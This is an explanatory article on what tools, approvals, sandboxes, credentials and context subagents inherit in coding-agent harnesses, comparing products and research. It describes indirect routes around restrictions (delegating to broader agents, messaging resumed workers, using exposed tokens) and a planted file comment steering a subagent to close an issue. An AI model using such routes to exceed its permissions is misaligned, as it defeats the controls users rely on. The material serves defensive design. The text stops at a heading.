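# What permissions subagents inherit when an orchestrator agent spawns them

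## What can a subagent be given when it is started?

A subagent is an AI agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. The program that runs both agents must decide which tools the subagent can use, which actions need a person's approval, which files and networks its commands can reach, which logins it uses, and how much of the earlier conversation it sees. Those choices largely determine how much damage results if the subagent misreads its task or follows an instruction that someone planted in a web page.

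### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program, called the harness, runs it in a loop and carries out some of its output as actions. *Agents for the Agent* (Ball, 2025) defines an agent as a model with tools that let it change something outside its context window, the text it can read at one time. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. It defines the harness as everything except the model, including the loop, the tools, the safety controls and the mechanisms for starting further agents.

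The model acts through tool calls. The harness sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as one to read the file `tax.py`. The harness checks the request against its rules and either runs or refuses it. It then adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

A parent agent usually starts a subagent with a tool call, as Ball explains. The parent writes a description of the subtask, and the harness starts a second loop with its own context. The subagent makes its own tool calls and returns a result. In a session that the programmer Simon Willison recorded, a search subagent looked through a blog's code for the part that displays changes between versions of a chapter. It returned a summary that named the file, the line numbers and the library function, which was enough for the parent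 to begin editing.

Developers call the parent an orchestrator when it divides up a task. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares it to a team lead that plans the work, delegates pieces of it and combines the results. Barbaste and colleagues reserve the word for a program that coordinates whole harnesses. The main reason to delegate is to keep the parent's context clean. Logs, search output and abandoned ideas pile up in a long session. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model for its coding agent Codex, warns that useful information gets buried and the model's performance declines. Subagents can also run in parallel, and a developer can give each one specialised instructions or a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the November 2026 documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, also lists enforcing limits on tools as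 a reason to use a subagent.

Delegation is expensive. According to June 2025 figures from Anthropic, which Willison quotes, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and systems of several agents use about 15 times as many. Details also get lost when every finding has to pass through the orchestrator. In October 2026 Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

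### Five things a subagent may receive

For example, an agent might be repairing a tax calculation in a web shop. It can read and edit files and run shell commands, and it has a login to the team's issue tracker. Before it changes anything, it starts a code searcher, a subagent whose task is to list every function that computes sales tax. The harness can pass on or withhold each of five things independently.

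The tool pool is the set of tools the harness offers the child. The searcher only needs to read files, so the harness can leave editing, the shell and the tracker out of the pool and refuse any call to them.

Approval rules determine which calls run immediately, which wait for a person and which the harness refuses. Suppose the user has allowed the parent's session to run shell commands without asking. If the searcher also has a shell, the harness can extend that consent to the searcher's commands or hold each one until the user approves it, without changing the searcher's tool pool.

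A sandbox is a set of limits the operating system enforces on a running command. The harness could start the searcher's shell with the project folder read-only but keep the folder writable for the parent. A command to overwrite `tax.py` would then fail, even though the shell is in the tool pool and no approval rule stopped it. Teaching slides from UT Austin separate sandboxes from approvals with two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" OpenAI describes the same two layers in Codex, where the sandbox covers commands the agent launches as well as built-in file operations.

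Credentials are the logins, keys and tokens that outside services accept. Many agents reach these services through an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol and often holds its own login. The searcher might share the parent's connection to the issue tracker, get a separate login that can read issues but not close them, or get neither. A searcher without the tracker tool may still have access to the login. If the tracker's token is in an environment variable that the searcher's shell can read, and the shell has network access, the searcher can use the token to contact the tracker directly.

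Context is the text the child starts with. A fresh searcher in Claude Code doesn't see the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. It starts with the task description the parent wrote and, usually, the project's standing instructions. A fork starts with a copy of the parent's conversation. Context can give a child access to things, though it looks less like a permission than the other four. For example, if the user pasted a password into the chat, a fork receives it. Context can also carry restrictions. If the user told the parent to stay out of the billing folder, a fresh child doesn't receive that instruction automatically, and Anthropic advises restating any such rule in the delegated task if the subagent needs it.

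A subagent definition in Claude Code has separate fields for tools, the permission mode (the setting that governs approvals), MCP servers, and whether the subagent works in its own copy of the repository. These fields are not fully independent, because some settings of the parent's session override the child's.

### Four policies for the tool pool

Harnesses and frameworks give a child its tools in four main ways. Under full inheritance, the child gets every tool its parent has, as forks do in Claude Code. Under inheritance with a denylist, the child gets the parent's tools except those on the list. With an allowlist, the child gets only the listed tools. Under separate configuration, a developer chooses each agent's tools independently of the parent's. Most handoffs work this way. One agent transfers the conversation to another, which takes over with whatever tools its developer gave it.

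Let *P* be the parent's tool pool, *D* the denylist and *A* the allowlist. The child's tools *T* are then

*T* = (*P* ∖ *D*) ∩ *A*

The subagent's tools, *T*, are the parent's tools, *P*, minus any on the denylist, *D*, and limited to those on the allowlist, *A*. Without a denylist, *D* is empty, and without an allowlist, *A* contains every tool, so with neither list the subagent inherits all the parent's tools (*T* = *P*). Claude Code applies the denylist first and then the allowlist, but a tool on both lists is removed in either order.

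In the web shop, *P* = {read, edit, shell, tracker}. The policies also differ in what happens when someone later gives the parent a tool that deploys the shop to its live server.

| Policy | Child's tools | The code searcher gets | After the parent gains "deploy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | *P* | read, edit, shell, tracker | searcher can deploy |
| Denylist, *D* = {edit} | *P* ∖ *D* | read, shell, tracker | searcher can deploy |
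| Allowlist, *A* = {read} | *P* ∩ *A* | read | no change |
| Separate configuration | a set *S*, chosen without regard to *P* | for example read and a code index the parent lacks | no change |

With the formula, *T* is always a subset of *P*, because neither list can add anything. Separate configuration does not guarantee this, and neither do some products that start from inheritance. For example, a Claude Code subagent definition can name its own MCP server, which gives the child tools that its parent never had.

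The case for giving the searcher less than *P* is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason given is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses one. The paper compares the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know". It offers all eight principles as warnings that a design needs a careful look, not as absolute rules. Least privilege is awkward to apply to subagents because the parent often writes "the job"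 at run time, long after a developer wrote the lists.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion, favours allowlists over denylists. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, if a tool's name is misspelt on a denylist, the searcher keeps a tool it was not supposed to have. If the name is misspelt on an allowlist, the searcher lacks a tool it needs, and if no entry on the list matches a tool, Claude Code usually stops the launch with an error.

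### Tool lists and effective authority

Security researchers distinguish permission from authority. In a mailing-list exchange in August 2026, Karp (2026) gave a compact example: you may have permission to call a service, and if the service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make that update. For a subagent, the tool list is a record of permissions. Its effective authority is the set of outcomes it can bring about by any permitted route. Writing *E* for that set, narrowing holds only if

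*E*(child) ⊆ *E*(parent)

and if the two sets are equal, the child holds no less than its parent.

A shorter tool list does not guarantee a smaller *E*. If the searcher loses its edit tool but keeps the shell, *T* shrinks from four tools to three. But a one-line shell command can also overwrite `tax.py`, so unless a sandbox blocks the write, the searcher can still make every file change it could make before. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found this arrangement in the planning configuration of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. A tool for starting other agents lets the searcher change files indirectly, if those agents can edit. The number of tools is a poor guide even to how capable an agent is. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, gives its model only a shell, yet its reported results on a standard test of software repair are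 in the same range as those of far larger systems.

A subagent with more tools can have less authority than one with fewer. A searcher with reading, editing and a shell, all inside a read-only sandbox, can change less than one with only reading and an unconfined shell. A child whose tools are a strict subset of its parent's can also have more authority than the parent, if its approval rules are looser or its login is more powerful. For example, if the searcher has only a shell but can run commands without approval, while the parent must wait for the user to approve each one, the searcher can delete a folder that the parent could not delete alone.

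Approvals affect who has to take part in an outcome more often than they affect whether it can happen. Chen and colleagues therefore define authority in terms of the smallest groups of participants, human or AI, that can bring about each outcome. In their bank example, one case handler can pay a client directly and another needs a reviewer's consent. The systems they belong to can make the same payment, but only the first handler can make it alone. Any comparison of parent and child therefore has to treat approvals the same way on both sides. It can count either only what each can do without anyone else's consent, or everything each can do once the necessary people agree. Starting a subagent can also give a second agent the parent's authority without adding a check.

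### The confused deputy

A correct account of what a program can do does not show on whose behalf it is acting. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and staff had given it a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could store them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given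 file.

The staff first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold another for the statistics. The user could then direct output to the billing file only if they already had the right to write there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

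If the code searcher holds the tracker login, it is in the same position as the compiler. It has a task from its parent and the user's login, and it reads files that anyone on the project may have written. If a comment in one of those files tells it to close an issue and it complies, the tracker receives a valid request under the user's login. A parent that passed capabilities would give the searcher a reference to one folder or issue instead of a login that opens them all.

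## Which tools do coding agents give their subagents?

Most coding agents let a subagent inherit tools from its parent, but they differ in what the subagent starts with and how a developer can restrict it. Claude Code starts with the main conversation's tools and filters them before applying the subagent's own definition. Codex copies the parent's configuration, and a developer restricts the subagent mainly through its sandbox. In the current version of OpenCode, the subagent's own settings determine what it may do, regardless of its parent's permissions. These rules change quickly. OpenCode's previous version used a different rule, and OpenAI removed a nesting limit from its list of Codex settings between June and September 2026.

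### How Claude Code builds the tool pool

According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code builds a subagent's tool set from the main conversation's built-in and MCP tools. It then applies two filters that the subagent's definition cannot turn off.

Claude Code's first filter removes certain tools from every subagent, even when its definition lists them. Most of these tools affect the whole session or interact with the user. `AskUserQuestion` puts a multiple-choice question to the user, `EndConversation` closes the main conversation, and `EnterPlanMode` switches to a read-only mode for exploring and planning. The filter also removes `ScheduleWakeup`, `WaitForMcpServers` and `Workflow`. A subagent loses `ExitPlanMode` unless its definition puts it in plan mode, and it loses `Agent`, the tool that starts subagents, if it is already at the maximum nesting depth the harness allows.

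The second filter applies to subagents that run in the background while the parent keeps working, as they do by default. A background subagent keeps every MCP tool but only 20 of the ordinary built-in tools. These cover reading, searching and editing files, running shell commands, using the web, loading skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) and messaging other agents. Claude Code keeps or removes `Agent` and `ExitPlanMode` according to the first filter's conditions. It removes every other built-in tool, whether inherited or named in the subagent's definition, and reports an error only if no tools remain. The same definition can therefore give a subagent different tools in the foreground and the background.

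This filter does little to protect outside services. A background subagent cannot schedule a job with `CronCreate`, but it can still close issues if the session has an MCP server for the team's tracker. Barbaste and colleagues read a March 2026 snapshot of the Claude Code source, which contains an earlier version of the list. That version had 16 tools, 15 of which are among the 20 that background subagents could keep in November.

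After both filters, Claude Code applies the definition's `disallowedTools` field, which is a denylist, and then its `tools` field, which is an allowlist. Let *P*, *D* and *A* again stand for the parent's pool, the denylist and the allowlist. If *F* is the set of tools the first filter removes and *B* is the set a background subagent may keep, then

*T* = (((*P* ∖ *F*) ∩ *B*) ∖ *D*) ∩ *A*

A foreground subagent skips the step with *B*. The formula leaves out a few additions. According to Anthropic's reference page on tools, a subagent with persistent memory also receives `Read`, `Write` and `Edit`, some subagents can regain two search tools their parent lacks, and some receive a tool for returning their report even if their definition denies it.

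### Four definitions in one session

Suppose the web-shop session runs on a Mac and its pool has nine entries: `Read`, `Edit`, `Write`, `Bash` (the shell), `WebFetch`, `Agent`, `AskUserQuestion`, `CronCreate` and the issue tracker's MCP tools, counted as one. The main agent starts a subagent in the background. The first filter removes `AskUserQuestion` and the second removes `CronCreate`. The subagent's definition then applies to the remaining seven entries. The last row shows a fork, which skips both filters, for comparison.

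| Definition | Tools the subagent gets |
|---|---|
| No tool fields | Read, Edit, Write, Bash, WebFetch, Agent, tracker |
| `tools: Read, Grep, Glob` | Read, Grep, Glob |
| `disallowedTools: Write, Edit` | Read, Bash, WebFetch, Agent, tracker |
| `tools: Read, Grep, Glob` with `memory: project` | Read, Grep, Glob, Write, Edit |
| Fork | all nine |

The allowlist gives the smallest pool, but the parent lacks two of its three tools. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code normally leaves `Grep` and `Glob` out of a session, so the model searches with shell commands instead. If a subagent lists either tool but not `Bash`, Claude Code restores the listed tool for that subagent alone. This breaks the rule that *T* is a subset of *P*, although the child can do less than its parent because it can search the project but has no shell with which to delete it.

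Despite its denylist, the third subagent can still use its shell to overwrite `tax.py`. It can also start another subagent. As Anthropic describes the rules, the tool pool of any subagent other than a fork starts from the main conversation's tools, and no rule removes the tools denied to the subagent that launched it. If that reading is right, the third subagent could start a general-purpose agent that has `Write` and `Edit`. Anthropic advises developers to remove `Agent` from the tools of a reviewer that should stay read-only.

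In the fourth definition, the `memory` field gives the subagent a directory of notes that lasts from one conversation to the next. Claude Code adds the three file tools so that the subagent can update the notes, which means it can edit files even though its `tools` line lists no tool for editing. Anthropic does not describe any restriction that limits these tools to the notes directory. If the user has turned off Claude Code's automatic memory, the `memory` field has no effect.

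### Settings that are easy to misread

In Claude Code, adding `Bash(git push *)` to a subagent's `disallowedTools` removes its whole shell, even though the entry names only one command. To block only pushes, a developer can put the same entry in the session's deny rules, which apply to both the main conversation and its subagents. Another option is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can refuse the call. In Anthropic's example, a database subagent keeps its shell, but a script rejects any command that contains words such as `INSERT` or `DELETE`.

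Getting a field's name wrong is more dangerous than getting a tool's name wrong. Claude Code ignores fields it does not recognise and reports no error in the session. If someone writes `tool:` instead of `tools:`, the definition has no allowlist, and the subagent inherits every tool available to subagents. Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people soon notice an allowlist error holds for mistakes in the list's entries, but not for a mistake in the field name that creates the list. Since version 2.1.296, Claude Code has named unrecognised fields in its debug log, but users have to start the program in debug mode and check the log to see them.

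MCP server names cause a similar problem. On a denylist, the entry `mcp__reports` withholds the tools of the `reports` server and also those of `reports__v2`, because their names start with the same characters. This error is on the safe side, since the subagent gets fewer tools than intended. On an allowlist, an entry for `reports__v2` must end in `__*` or it matches nothing.

The `skills` field loads the full text of the named skills when the subagent starts, but it does not limit the subagent to them. The subagent can still find and use other skills in the project, and only removing the `Skill` tool prevents that.

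When two subagent definitions share a name, Claude Code uses the one from the higher-priority location. An organisation's managed definitions outrank a project's, which outrank a user's personal ones, and plugin definitions rank lowest. If a user has a `code-reviewer` with three tools and opens a repository whose own `code-reviewer` has no `tools` line, the session uses the repository's version. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores any permission mode, hooks or MCP servers that a plugin's subagent definition declares.

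In Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets programmers build on the same harness, the name `allowed_tools` is also ambiguous. The option approves tools in advance but doesn't limit which tools are available. In an example in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a test-running subagent can therefore have `Bash` even though the main agent's `allowed_tools` lists only reading, searching and `Agent`. A `tools` line in a subagent's definition does limit the subagent's tools.

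### Built-in agents and forks

Claude Code comes with several subagents, so developers do not have to define their own. Explore searches a codebase, and Plan gathers information before the main agent proposes a plan. Both have read-only tools, with `Write` and `Edit` denied, although an agent that keeps a shell may not be strictly read-only. The general-purpose agent and `claude`, a catch-all for tasks that fit no specialised agent, have every tool available to subagents. One helper configures the status line, and another answers questions about Claude Code.

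A narrow custom definition therefore limits only the subagent type it defines. The parent chooses a type based on the descriptions, and it may choose general-purpose for a task that the developer meant for the three-tool reviewer. If the restriction matters, the developer also needs a rule about which types the parent may start.

Claude Code gives a fork exactly the same tools as its parent, partly to reduce cost. A model provider can reuse its processing of the start of a request if an earlier request began with identical text. A fork has the same system prompt and tool definitions as its parent, so its first request can reuse the parent's cache and costs less than a fresh subagent that needs the same background. Removing a tool would change the text that has to match. Some of the tools a fork receives don't work. Calling `EndConversation` from a fork doesn't end the conversation, and a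 fork cannot start another fork.

Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has let the model start forks on its own by default, including in applications built with the SDK. Interactive terminal sessions have allowed this since version 2.1.232. A developer who wants only narrow subagents can add the deny rule `Agent(fork)`, which stops forks and leaves other subagent types available.

### Codex narrows the sandbox

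A custom agent in Codex is a TOML configuration file that Codex loads as an extra layer of settings for the child's session. The file must contain a name, a description and instructions. If it omits other session settings, such as the sandbox mode, MCP servers or skills configuration, the child inherits them from its parent. This rule appears in OpenAI's June 2026 documentation and in the September edition. Codex chooses the child's model through a longer order of precedence, but also falls back to the parent's model.

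OpenAI's fields for this file don't include a list of allowed tools like Claude Code's. A developer can mark an agent read-only with `sandbox_mode`, give it particular MCP servers or switch off a skill. Codex therefore tends to leave the shell in the child's tool pool and limit what its commands can change, which is arguably a more direct way to control file changes. In the terms used for effective authority, this narrows *E* more than *T*.

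Omitting the sandbox mode from a subagent's file can easily leave it with write access it doesn't need, as in OpenAI's own example, which divides the review of a code change among three agents. The files for `pr_explorer` and `reviewer` set a read-only sandbox. The file for `docs_researcher`, which looks up documentation through an MCP server, sets no sandbox mode but includes the instruction "Do not make code changes." If the parent can write to the project, so can `docs_researcher`, and only the instruction discourages it from doing so. In a second example, the `browser_debugger` agent has a sandbox that allows writing to the workspace and an instruction not to edit application code.

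Settings that the user changes during a session can also override those in the child's file. In the July 2026 forum thread *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, one user gave this as a working rule: "The child TOML cannot safely narrow a more powerful parent." That is one person's policy after trouble with a particular release, and OpenAI documents read-only custom agents as a supported use. Whether a child stays read-only under a more powerful parent depends on which approval and sandbox settings take precedence.

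Codex has three built-in agents: `default` for general work, `worker` for making changes and `explorer` for reading code. A custom agent with the same name replaces the built-in one. OpenAI describes `explorer` as read-heavy, but that doesn't guarantee its sandbox is read-only. In ChatGPT Work, subagents run on OpenAI's servers and use the tools available to the parent chat.

### OpenCode stopped copying the parent's denials

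OpenCode treats tools and permissions as one system. Each agent has an ordered list of rules, and each rule allows, denies or requires approval for an action such as editing or running a shell command. A subagent runs in its own session, called a child session. Barbaste and colleagues found that in version 1.17.18, from July 2026, the child session inherited the parent's deny rules and its rules about folders outside the project, but not what the parent was allowed to do. If a rule denied a tool completely, OpenCode hid the tool from the model.

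A subagent gets its abilities from its own definition but inherits prohibitions from the agents above it. A planning agent that may not edit files therefore cannot get around the restriction by delegating the edit, as long as the restriction is written as a deny rule.

OpenCode V2 works differently. Its July 2026 documentation stated that a child "currently uses its own configured permissions, not a restricted copy of the parent's permissions". The word "currently" suggested that the design might change, but the October and November editions of OpenCode's *Agents* kept the rule. The parent's permissions now control which agents it may start, and each child then follows its own rules.

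Suppose the parent in the web shop isn't allowed to edit files but can start the built-in General agent, which has broad tool access. Under the July rule in version 1.17.18, General would have inherited the denial and could not have edited `tax.py` with the editing tool, but under the V2 rule it can. Chen and colleagues found this kind of indirect route in OpenCode's planning configuration. Developers can close it in V2 with a rule that denies the parent every subagent and a later rule that allows only `reviewer`, but they have to consider the subagents' permissions when writing the parent's.

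OpenCode applies the last rule that matches and reads global rules before an agent's rules, so an agent's rule overrides a global one when both match. For example, a global rule can require approval for every shell command while the Build agent's rule allows `git status` without asking. An agent's rule that allows all shell commands would also override a global rule against `git push`. OpenCode lets developers hide an agent from menus and from the list given to the model, but warns that hiding is not a security control.

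The other built-in subagent, Explore, reads code and web sources without editing files. Build and Plan are the two visible primary agents, so a user can run a whole session with them.

### What a study of eleven harnesses found

Subagents had become common by spring 2026. In March, Willison (2026) linked to documentation for them in seven products, including Cursor and Visual Studio Code. GitHub Copilot has them too, as Awesome Copilot's *Agents and Subagents* explains. Barbaste and colleagues give a more detailed comparison because they read source code.

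The researchers chose eleven harnesses that vary in design, maturity and market position, and used the newest version of each available in July 2026. They compared the code along seven dimensions, including orchestration. For eight of the harnesses, they also had copies from April and could trace what had changed. Claude Code is closed source, so they used a copy of its code that had been circulating since March and was older than the commercial release by July. The study describes the designs but does not rank them. It can establish which checks the programmers wrote, but the researchers did not start subagents and test what they could reach. Reading code carefully can still lead to mistakes, and the July edition corrects one in the April edition about the language of Codex's policy files.

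Nine of the eleven coding agents can run more than one agent, though Pi needs an extension to do so. Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent cannot. The researchers sorted the designs into six patterns, ranging from a single agent, to a parent that waits for one child at a time, to agents on different machines that communicate through a shared protocol. They found more variety in orchestration than in any other part of the harness.

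Hermes, an assistant and coding agent from Nous Research, has the strictest inheritance rule in the study. As a deliberate safeguard, it gives a child only tools that the parent also has (*T* ⊆ *P*). A comment in the code reads: "subagent must not gain tools the parent lacks". Hermes then removes six more tools, so by default a child cannot start agents, question the user, write to memory or schedule work. The rule doesn't limit what the child can do with the remaining tools, and the child inherits the parent's credentials.

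Mistral Vibe instead lets a parent delegate only to agent profiles tagged "sub-agent". In version 2.19.1, the read-only `explore` profile was the only one with that tag, so a parent could not delegate to a profile that can write. The child still inherits the parent's store of permissions already granted.

In version 0.50.0, Gemini CLI gives each subagent a separate tool registry based on the agent's definition. The built-in generalist gets every registered tool, with a limit of 20 turns and ten minutes. Google had ended the service for consumer accounts in June 2026 and was moving users to a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI, so this version may not reflect what most of those users now run.

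OpenHands lets developers set the tools, skills and permission mode in each subagent's definition, much as Claude Code does. OpenHands also has built-in agents for exploring code, running shell commands and researching the web, plus a general-purpose one. Pi's extension starts each subagent as a separate program and passes it a list of tools on the command line.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people reach through messaging services and that sends coding work to other agents. Its subagents get nearly all its tools, but not the session tools, which an agent uses to inspect, message and start other sessions. In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers added controls for subagents that start their own subagents, including a limit based on depth and a tool policy for the nested agents.

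Barbaste and colleagues argue that so many separate projects arriving at a parent agent with workers is strong evidence of convergent evolution, but their own findings weaken the claim that the projects were independent. They report that OpenHands's delegation tool closely resembles Claude Code's, that OpenClaw is credited in the Hermes code as the model for part of Hermes's orchestrator prompt, and that Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hook events almost word for word. Copying explains some of the similarity, but the projects still handle permissions differently. Hermes uses an intersection of tool lists, the older OpenCode uses inherited denials, and its successor uses independent definitions.

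### The right to start more agents

A harness can grant or withhold the ability to start subagents. In most of these products, the model starts one by calling a tool, which is named `Agent` in Claude Code. Claude Code does not ask for permission to launch a subagent, but it checks the calls the subagent makes, so a user with strict approval rules might first learn of a subagent when it tries to run a command.

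By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents under the main conversation. A regular subagent in the third layer does not receive the `Agent` tool, so it cannot spawn others. A fork in that layer has the tool but gets an error when it calls it. Users can change the limit with an environment variable, and a value of 1 prevents subagents from spawning their own.

Codex was more conservative in June 2026. OpenAI set the default depth to 1, which it said "allows a direct child agent to spawn but prevents deeper nesting". This wording leaves some doubt about whether the child can start an agent of its own, but the code change *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* shows that it cannot under the default. Codex disables the collaboration feature for a new child if the child's depth equals or exceeds the limit. The main session has depth 0 and its child has depth 1, so the child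 is already at the default limit.

OpenAI's September settings table no longer includes the depth limit. It lists a switch that turns all multi-agent tools on or off, and a cap on how many subagent threads can be open at once. Codex may still enforce a depth limit internally, but developers can no longer rely on the documented default of 1. The spawning tools already varied by model in July, when Barbaste and colleagues found two generations of them in the code and a setting that chose between them.

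OpenAI set the default low because a vague instruction to delegate can repeat at every level. If each agent starts four others, one layer contains 4 subagents, but three layers contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. Caps on concurrent agents limit the load at any moment but not the total number of subagents. Claude Code won't start another subagent while 20 are running, but it has no limit on the number started over a session. Codex allowed 6 open threads by default in June, and Hermes allows 3 children at a time.

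In June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, instructions in a project's instruction file or a skill could also trigger them, so whoever writes a repository's instruction file can influence how many agents a session starts.

To control what subagents can do, and not just how many layers of them there are, a developer needs a list of permitted types. Claude Code accepts one in the form `Agent(worker, researcher)`, but only in the definition of an agent that runs the main conversation. In a subagent's definition, Claude Code grants the `Agent` tool and ignores the names in brackets, so a coordinator written with two permitted types can start any type when it runs as a subagent. To restrict it reliably in that case, a developer can remove `Agent` from the definition or block particular types with deny rules in the session's settings. OpenCode puts its rules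 about subagents in each agent's permissions, and its documentation lists no exception for agents that run as subagents.

A subagent without `Agent` can still reach other agents through `SendMessage`, which background subagents keep. It can use `SendMessage` to give more work to an agent that has already finished, and that agent resumes with the tools it had when it first ran. A reviewer that cannot edit might therefore ask an earlier worker to make a change, if it still has `SendMessage` and can identify the worker. Anthropic does not let a message from another agent count as the user's approval or change the recipient's permission settings. Resumed agents don't count against the limit of 20 when they start. An allowlist that omits both `Agent` and `SendMessage` prevents a subagent from spawning other agents or messaging them.

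### Defaults and limits by product

Several of the rules in this comparison are less than a year old, so dates and versions matter. The entries for Gemini CLI, Hermes, Mistral Vibe, OpenHands and Pi are based on the code that Barbaste and colleagues read in July 2026.

| Product | What a subagent gets by default | How a developer narrows it | Depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | The main conversation's tools after two filters; a fork gets its parent's exact pool | Allowlist, denylist, hooks, session deny rules | Three layers, adjustable |
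| Codex, September 2026 | The parent's settings wherever its own file is silent | Sandbox mode, MCP servers, skills | 1 by default in June; no longer in the settings table |
| OpenCode 1.17.18, July 2026 | Its own permissions plus the parent's denials | Permission rules | Nesting off by default; no numeric cap once enabled |
| OpenCode V2, November 2026 | Its own permissions | Permission rules, including which agents each agent may start | General cannot start subagents; permissions govern the rest |
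| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | The tools in its definition; the generalist gets all of them | Tool settings in the definition | One local layer |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Nearly all tools except session tools | Tool policy | Nesting allowed, with controls based on depth |
| Hermes 0.18.2 | Tools the parent also has, minus six | Tool sets | 1, unless a setting and a special role allow more |
| Mistral Vibe 2.19.1 | The read-only `explore` profile | Tagged profiles only | 1 |
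| OpenHands SDK 1.34.0 | The tools of the chosen agent type | Tools, skills and permission mode in the definition | Nesting allowed |
| Pi 0.80.6, with extension | A separate Pi process | Tool list passed at launch | None |

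## Which approval and sandbox settings carry over, and who answers a subagent's request?

A subagent can request a call to any tool in its pool, but the harness decides whether the call runs. In Claude Code, that decision depends largely on the main conversation's permission mode, which often overrides the mode in the subagent's definition. Codex relies more on the sandbox, and choices the user makes during a session override the settings in the subagent's file. When a call needs approval, the request may go to the user or to a second model. In runs with nobody to ask, the harness usually refuses the call.

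### From an available tool to an approved call

Suppose the code searcher in the web shop has a shell and tries to run `npm install`. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for the Agent SDK, Claude Code puts the call through up to six checks:

1. Hooks can refuse the call.
2. Deny rules can refuse it.
3. Ask rules can send it for confirmation.
4. The permission mode can approve it.
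5. Allow rules can approve it.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, Claude Code asks for a decision. In an SDK application, the request goes to `canUseTool`, a function the developer supplies.

Deny and ask rules still apply to a call that a hook has approved. Claude Code checks the permission mode before the allow rules, so a short list of approved tools does not restrict a permissive mode. If a developer approves only `Read` in advance but starts the session in `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code still approves calls to the shell and the editing tools.

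The session's deny rules also apply to subagents and hold in every mode, so they are the most dependable way to stop a particular call. They can still be bypassed. For example, a rule against writing to a folder blocks the file tools and ordinary shell redirection, but a script that opens files itself can still write there.

### The main conversation's mode usually wins in Claude Code

A Claude Code subagent runs in the main conversation's permission mode unless its definition sets `permissionMode`. The main conversation's mode determines whether that setting takes effect. The middle column below follows the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the last column follows the November rules for subagents.

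| Main conversation's mode | What it runs without asking | Mode of a subagent that sets its own |
|---|---|---|
| `default`, also called Manual | Reads | The subagent's setting, with two exceptions |
| `dontAsk` | Calls approved in advance; it refuses the rest | The subagent's setting, with two exceptions |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands a classifier approves where auto mode is available | `plan` |
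| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands | `acceptEdits` |
| `auto` | Everything, with background safety checks | `auto` |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | `bypassPermissions` |

Both exceptions prevent a subagent's definition from giving it a mode it shouldn't have. Claude Code ignores a subagent's `bypassPermissions` setting unless the main conversation is also in that mode. It ignores `auto` if auto mode isn't available to the subagent, for example because its model doesn't support it. Anthropic added the first exception in version 2.1.267, so in earlier versions a subagent's definition could apparently turn off its permission prompts while the main agent still had to ask.

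A developer can't use `permissionMode` to make a subagent stricter than a permissive parent. If the main conversation is in `bypassPermissions`, a reviewer subagent whose definition sets `plan` also runs in `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave with fewer constraints than the main agent, and that inheriting this mode gives them full, autonomous access to the system. A few actions still need approval, including any call that matches an ask rule and any attempt to delete a critical folder.

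This restriction now affects most interactive sessions. Since version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode, which ignores a subagent's own setting, unless the user or their organisation has chosen another mode. According to Anthropic, non-interactive runs started with `claude -p` or the SDK begin in `default` mode in current versions. A reviewer subagent set to plan mode can therefore run in that mode in a nightly script but in auto mode at a developer's terminal.

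Subagents began inheriting plan mode more recently than the other modes. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed only `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` and `auto` as modes a subagent could not override. By November the list included `plan`, so that the main agent could not avoid plan review by giving the work to a subagent. If a subagent in a planning session sets `dontAsk`, it stays in plan mode, but Claude Code refuses actions it would otherwise ask the user to approve. Members of an agent team, a group of sessions that Claude supervises, follow separate rules.

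### A subagent can need fewer approvals than its parent

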